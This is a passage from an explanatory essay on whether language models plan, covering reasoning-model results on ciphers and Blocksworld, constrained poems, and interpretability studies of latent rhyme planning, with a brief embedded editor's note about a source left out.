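A better objection is that long reasoning uses too many tokens. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by hand takes 225 one-digit products, so even 5,000 tokens is more than 20 tokens per product. Kreitner and colleagues call both long reasoning and outside tools "crutches" that make up for weak arithmetic inside the model. That is a fair complaint about efficiency, but people use paper for the same calculations, and needing it doesn't mean they can't calculate.

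More room to work has not removed every effect of next-word prediction, either. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview some of the tasks on which GPT-4 had done worse when the correct answer was unlikely text. o1 was often much better than earlier models, but it also did worse when the answer was unlikely. On simple ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet, its accuracy was 92% when the answer was a very likely sentence and 47% when it was a very unlikely one. It also tended to use more tokens on the unlikely answers. The effect also appeared when o1 reversed lists of words, the skill GPT-4 needed for the last line of its poem.

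o1 was less affected than earlier models by how common a task was. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), though using the second letters took far more tokens. The accuracy gap returned on harder tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. With less likely messages, it was better at ciphers that shift letters by 13 places, which are common online, than at ones that shift them by 12.

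McCoy and colleagues used o1's default settings and did not report on tools. The cipher results make it unlikely that o1 was running hidden code, since a program that shifts letters works equally well on probable and improbable sentences. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias could enter as the model writes its chain of thought or as it chooses between possible chains. Either way, the lack-of-room view needs a qualification, because written working gives a model more steps, but the model still produces each step by predicting tokens and is still more reliable when the right token is likely.

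<!-- Note for the editor: this section leaves out the 2026 study of frontier models answering without a chain of thought, which the brief asks for. The researcher's note says the paper was barred as "not to be used" and that you should confirm whether the authors' blog post about it may be used. I found no such confirmation. If you approve it, the study fits after the two paragraphs on Bolton and colleagues. -->

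## Evidence from planning problems and poems

A sum involves no choices, so better arithmetic is weak evidence that a model can plan. Planning problems test this more directly. In Blocksworld, a standard example, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks on a table into a given pattern, moving one block at a time and only when nothing is on top of it. As in the Towers of Hanoi, it helps to look ahead.

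### Plans worked out in writing

PlanBench, a test that researchers at Arizona State University developed in 2022, includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that GPT-4 solved about a third of them. When they disguised the same problems by changing the vocabulary, GPT-4 solved only one, or 26 when the prompt included a worked example. Telling GPT-4 how to translate the disguised words back raised its score only to 10%, so it probably relied heavily on the problems looking familiar.

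In September 2024 o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. It solved only 23.6% of a set of longer problems that needed at least 20 moves. The researchers also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

These answers cost about $42 per 100 problems, against $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner (a program that uses fixed rules to search for a valid sequence of actions), solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (2025), a longer study by the same group (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues), includes a case in which other ways of using extra computation did just as well as o1 at the same price. This fits the view that GPT-4 mainly lacked room to work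 through the problems.

Newer models have surpassed these scores. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, updated 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some had hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers then repeated the test with all the names replaced by random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

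| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues did not test GPT-4 itself. They think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains its huge lead over GPT-4.1, though the two models may well differ in other ways.

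Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost to it in the other four. Much of its lead came from two domains where plans repeat the same few actions, and it was well behind, 15 to 22, in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the stacks. This works with very little foresight, but the plan can be longer than necessary. The test accepted any valid plan. Finding the shortest one is harder, and classical planners are still clearly better at it.

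So a model can sometimes solve a problem without looking far ahead, but it still has to keep a long answer free of fatal errors. GPT-5, for example, found a valid plan with 1,729 steps. Such results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's argument that errors compound as an answer gets longer.

Scrambling the names doesn't rule out memory, because a model may recognise a puzzle by its structure. Gemini's chain of thought showed that it often recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. But it never identified the other four, and it still solved 134 of their problems with scrambled names, compared with 141 with normal names.

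Lower computing requirements are still a good reason to use a classical planner. Scorpion Maidu and the other classical planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per problem, and they typically needed only seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone takes up more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory.

Writing more doesn't help models with every part of planning, either. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions. Larger models and longer chains of thought did better on single steps, such as which actions are possible now and what they would change. They did hardly any better on questions about the whole problem, such as whether any sequence of actions could reach a given state. The researchers also let the models keep files of positions to explore and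 dead ends to avoid. Eight models could use these files properly, but seven of them showed no overall gain over an ordinary chain of thought. The weakness in these smaller models resembles the missing global understanding that "Sparks of AGI" described, though the best commercial models may not share it.

### Poems with room for drafts

OpenAI used a poem to show what o1-preview could do. In a video transcribed on the language-learning site VoiceTube, a presenter asks for six lines about squirrels playing koalas at soccer, with four constraints:

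- the last word of line two ends with "i"
- the second word of line three begins with "u"
- the second-to-last word of line five is "eucalyptus"
- every word in the last line has two syllables

GPT-4o, which answered immediately, met only some of them. The presenter said this was because it had to get everything right on the first try and could not check and revise the poem.

o1-preview wrote a chain of thought first. According to the summary on screen, it considered "alibi" and "ski" for the second line, discarded phrases that didn't fit, tried out two-syllable words, and checked the poem against the instructions. The finished poem used "safari" and met all four constraints.

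This was one prompt, and OpenAI chose it to promote a product. Each constraint applies to a single line, much like those in the acrostic that GPT-4 could already write. The "eucalyptus" constraint comes closest to requiring lookahead, since the writer has to know that the line will end one word later.

Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* gives a neater example, a prompt that failed on GPT-4o but worked on o1-preview. It asks how many words are in the model's own reply. In a reply such as "This answer has five words", the number comes before the end of the sentence, so a model that answers immediately has to predict the sentence's length, while one that writes a draft first can count the words.

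Nobody seems to have published a rerun of GPT-4's reversed-line poem on a reasoning model. The experiment would take little work. A simple program could check the word order, though a person would still have to judge whether the last line made sense.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the open reasoning model of that name, includes a chain of thought for a poem that must end with "was tentacles all along". The model starts from the ending, picks an underwater setting and perhaps a treasure hunt to suit it, and then works out how to build suspense. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that models trained only on finished stories would not learn this kind of preparation. The user had already supplied the twist, so the example shows the model working backwards from an ending but not inventing a surprise.

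Drafting has improved open-ended writing less than mathematics. *R2-Write* (2026) attributes this gap to a lack of effective reflection and revision in current reasoning models. In that study, training models on chains of thought with many revisions and rewarding useful reflection improved the results significantly.

### Planning a line without writing it down

A model might also plan without writing a draft. In latent planning, it chooses a later word internally and writes the words before it to fit. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the end of the first line restricts the end of the second.

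Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

These features also influenced the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. Suppressing them produced a differently constructed line that led to "habit". The intervention worked only at the line break.

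The researchers then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which builds toward "green" but no longer rhymes with "light".

This is good evidence that Claude can plan a line, but not that it always does. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, either their tool missed the features or Claude improvised. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment in full, because the model and the tool are proprietary.

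### The same question in open models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for latent planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They required that a model's internal representation of a later word cause it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). Emmanuel Ameisen also worked on the Claude study.

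The simplest test asked models to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so a model has to select "accountant" before it can choose between "a" and "an". The largest model correctly wrote "an" more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely. On a similar task, smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

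Couplets gave a weaker result. The 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line. When the researchers changed the stored sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. A few features did prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

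Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher-forcing may be part of the reason, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" is given the correct "an" anyway and so is penalized little for failing to plan. They expect reinforcement learning to put more pressure on models to plan.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more positive conclusion. They calculated the difference between a model's average internal state for lines with one rhyme and for lines with another, then added that difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

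Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in the second line make its rhyme more likely. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, leaving, for example, "And stood for years, enduring every", and asked the model to supply the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. The researchers therefore call implicit planning universal, though weaker in small models.

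In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for a plan at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found none. Injecting "around" there in one model made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the effect didn't last, and the line typically kept the old rhyme, as in "Around the beach he soon found out".

Jacopin's cleanest experiment used Gemma 2 2B and pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third line. Jacopin copied the model's entire internal state at the line break from one poem to the other, which should have copied any plan stored there. The fourth line used the other poem's rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the copying. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment could have detected an effect in as few as 1.4% of lines. Jacopin describes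 the plan as "not recovered" and does not claim to have refuted the Claude result.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. In one of Hanna and Ameisen's examples, the first line ends with "stayed" and the Qwen model ends the second with "shadows laid". The model could write most of the second line without having selected a rhyme, then choose "laid" based on "stayed". Changing the model's internal state at "stayed" would change the rhyme whether or not the model had planned it, so seeing this effect in all 23 models is not enough to show planning.

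The missing-word test is better evidence because it measures whether the second line leads to the rhyme on its own. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, which may have hidden small differences between the contexts. But a line can pass the missing-word test because of a short phrase near its end. Both results could be right if most of these models prepare a rhyme a few words ahead and seldom plan a whole line.

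*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) helps explain the results at the line break. Ma and Rui trained simple predictors to identify the coming rhyme from the internal states of Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. In the larger models, the state at the line break contained a lot of information about the rhyme. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme to test whether the model used the information.

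The replacement clearly changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. At the best layer, it produced the other rhyme in 63% of samples, although with only five pairs of prompts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. It had almost no effect in the other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Those models still relied on the last word of the first line.

| Study | Models | Evidence of a plan at the line break |
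|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Injected word ends the line in 70% of cases |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Pronounced in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B only |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion parameters | Other rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, almost none elsewhere |
| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | None found |

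Size probably matters, since Jacopin tested only small models and Hanna and Ameisen found more latent planning in larger ones. But it can't be the whole explanation if Gemma2 9B uses the line break and a Llama model almost eight times as large does not. The architecture or training of particular models must also matter.

The methods also differ. Lindsey and colleagues started with a word that Claude had written and traced which features led to it. Jacopin had no such tool for the open models and searched for features that directly promote rhyming words, which could miss a more abstract plan. The results also depended heavily on which feature was chosen. In one small model, replacing a single injected feature changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to almost 34,000-fold. Jacopin's result for Gemma 2 2B is stronger evidence because it came from copying the whole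 internal state, which doesn't require choosing a feature, but it covers only one model.

Even where latent planning occurs, it may depend on a form that requires it, such as the couplet. Ma and Rui tried to predict the token eight places ahead from a model's internal state. In ordinary text, they did no better than word frequencies alone would allow, but they did far better in couplets, where the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break.
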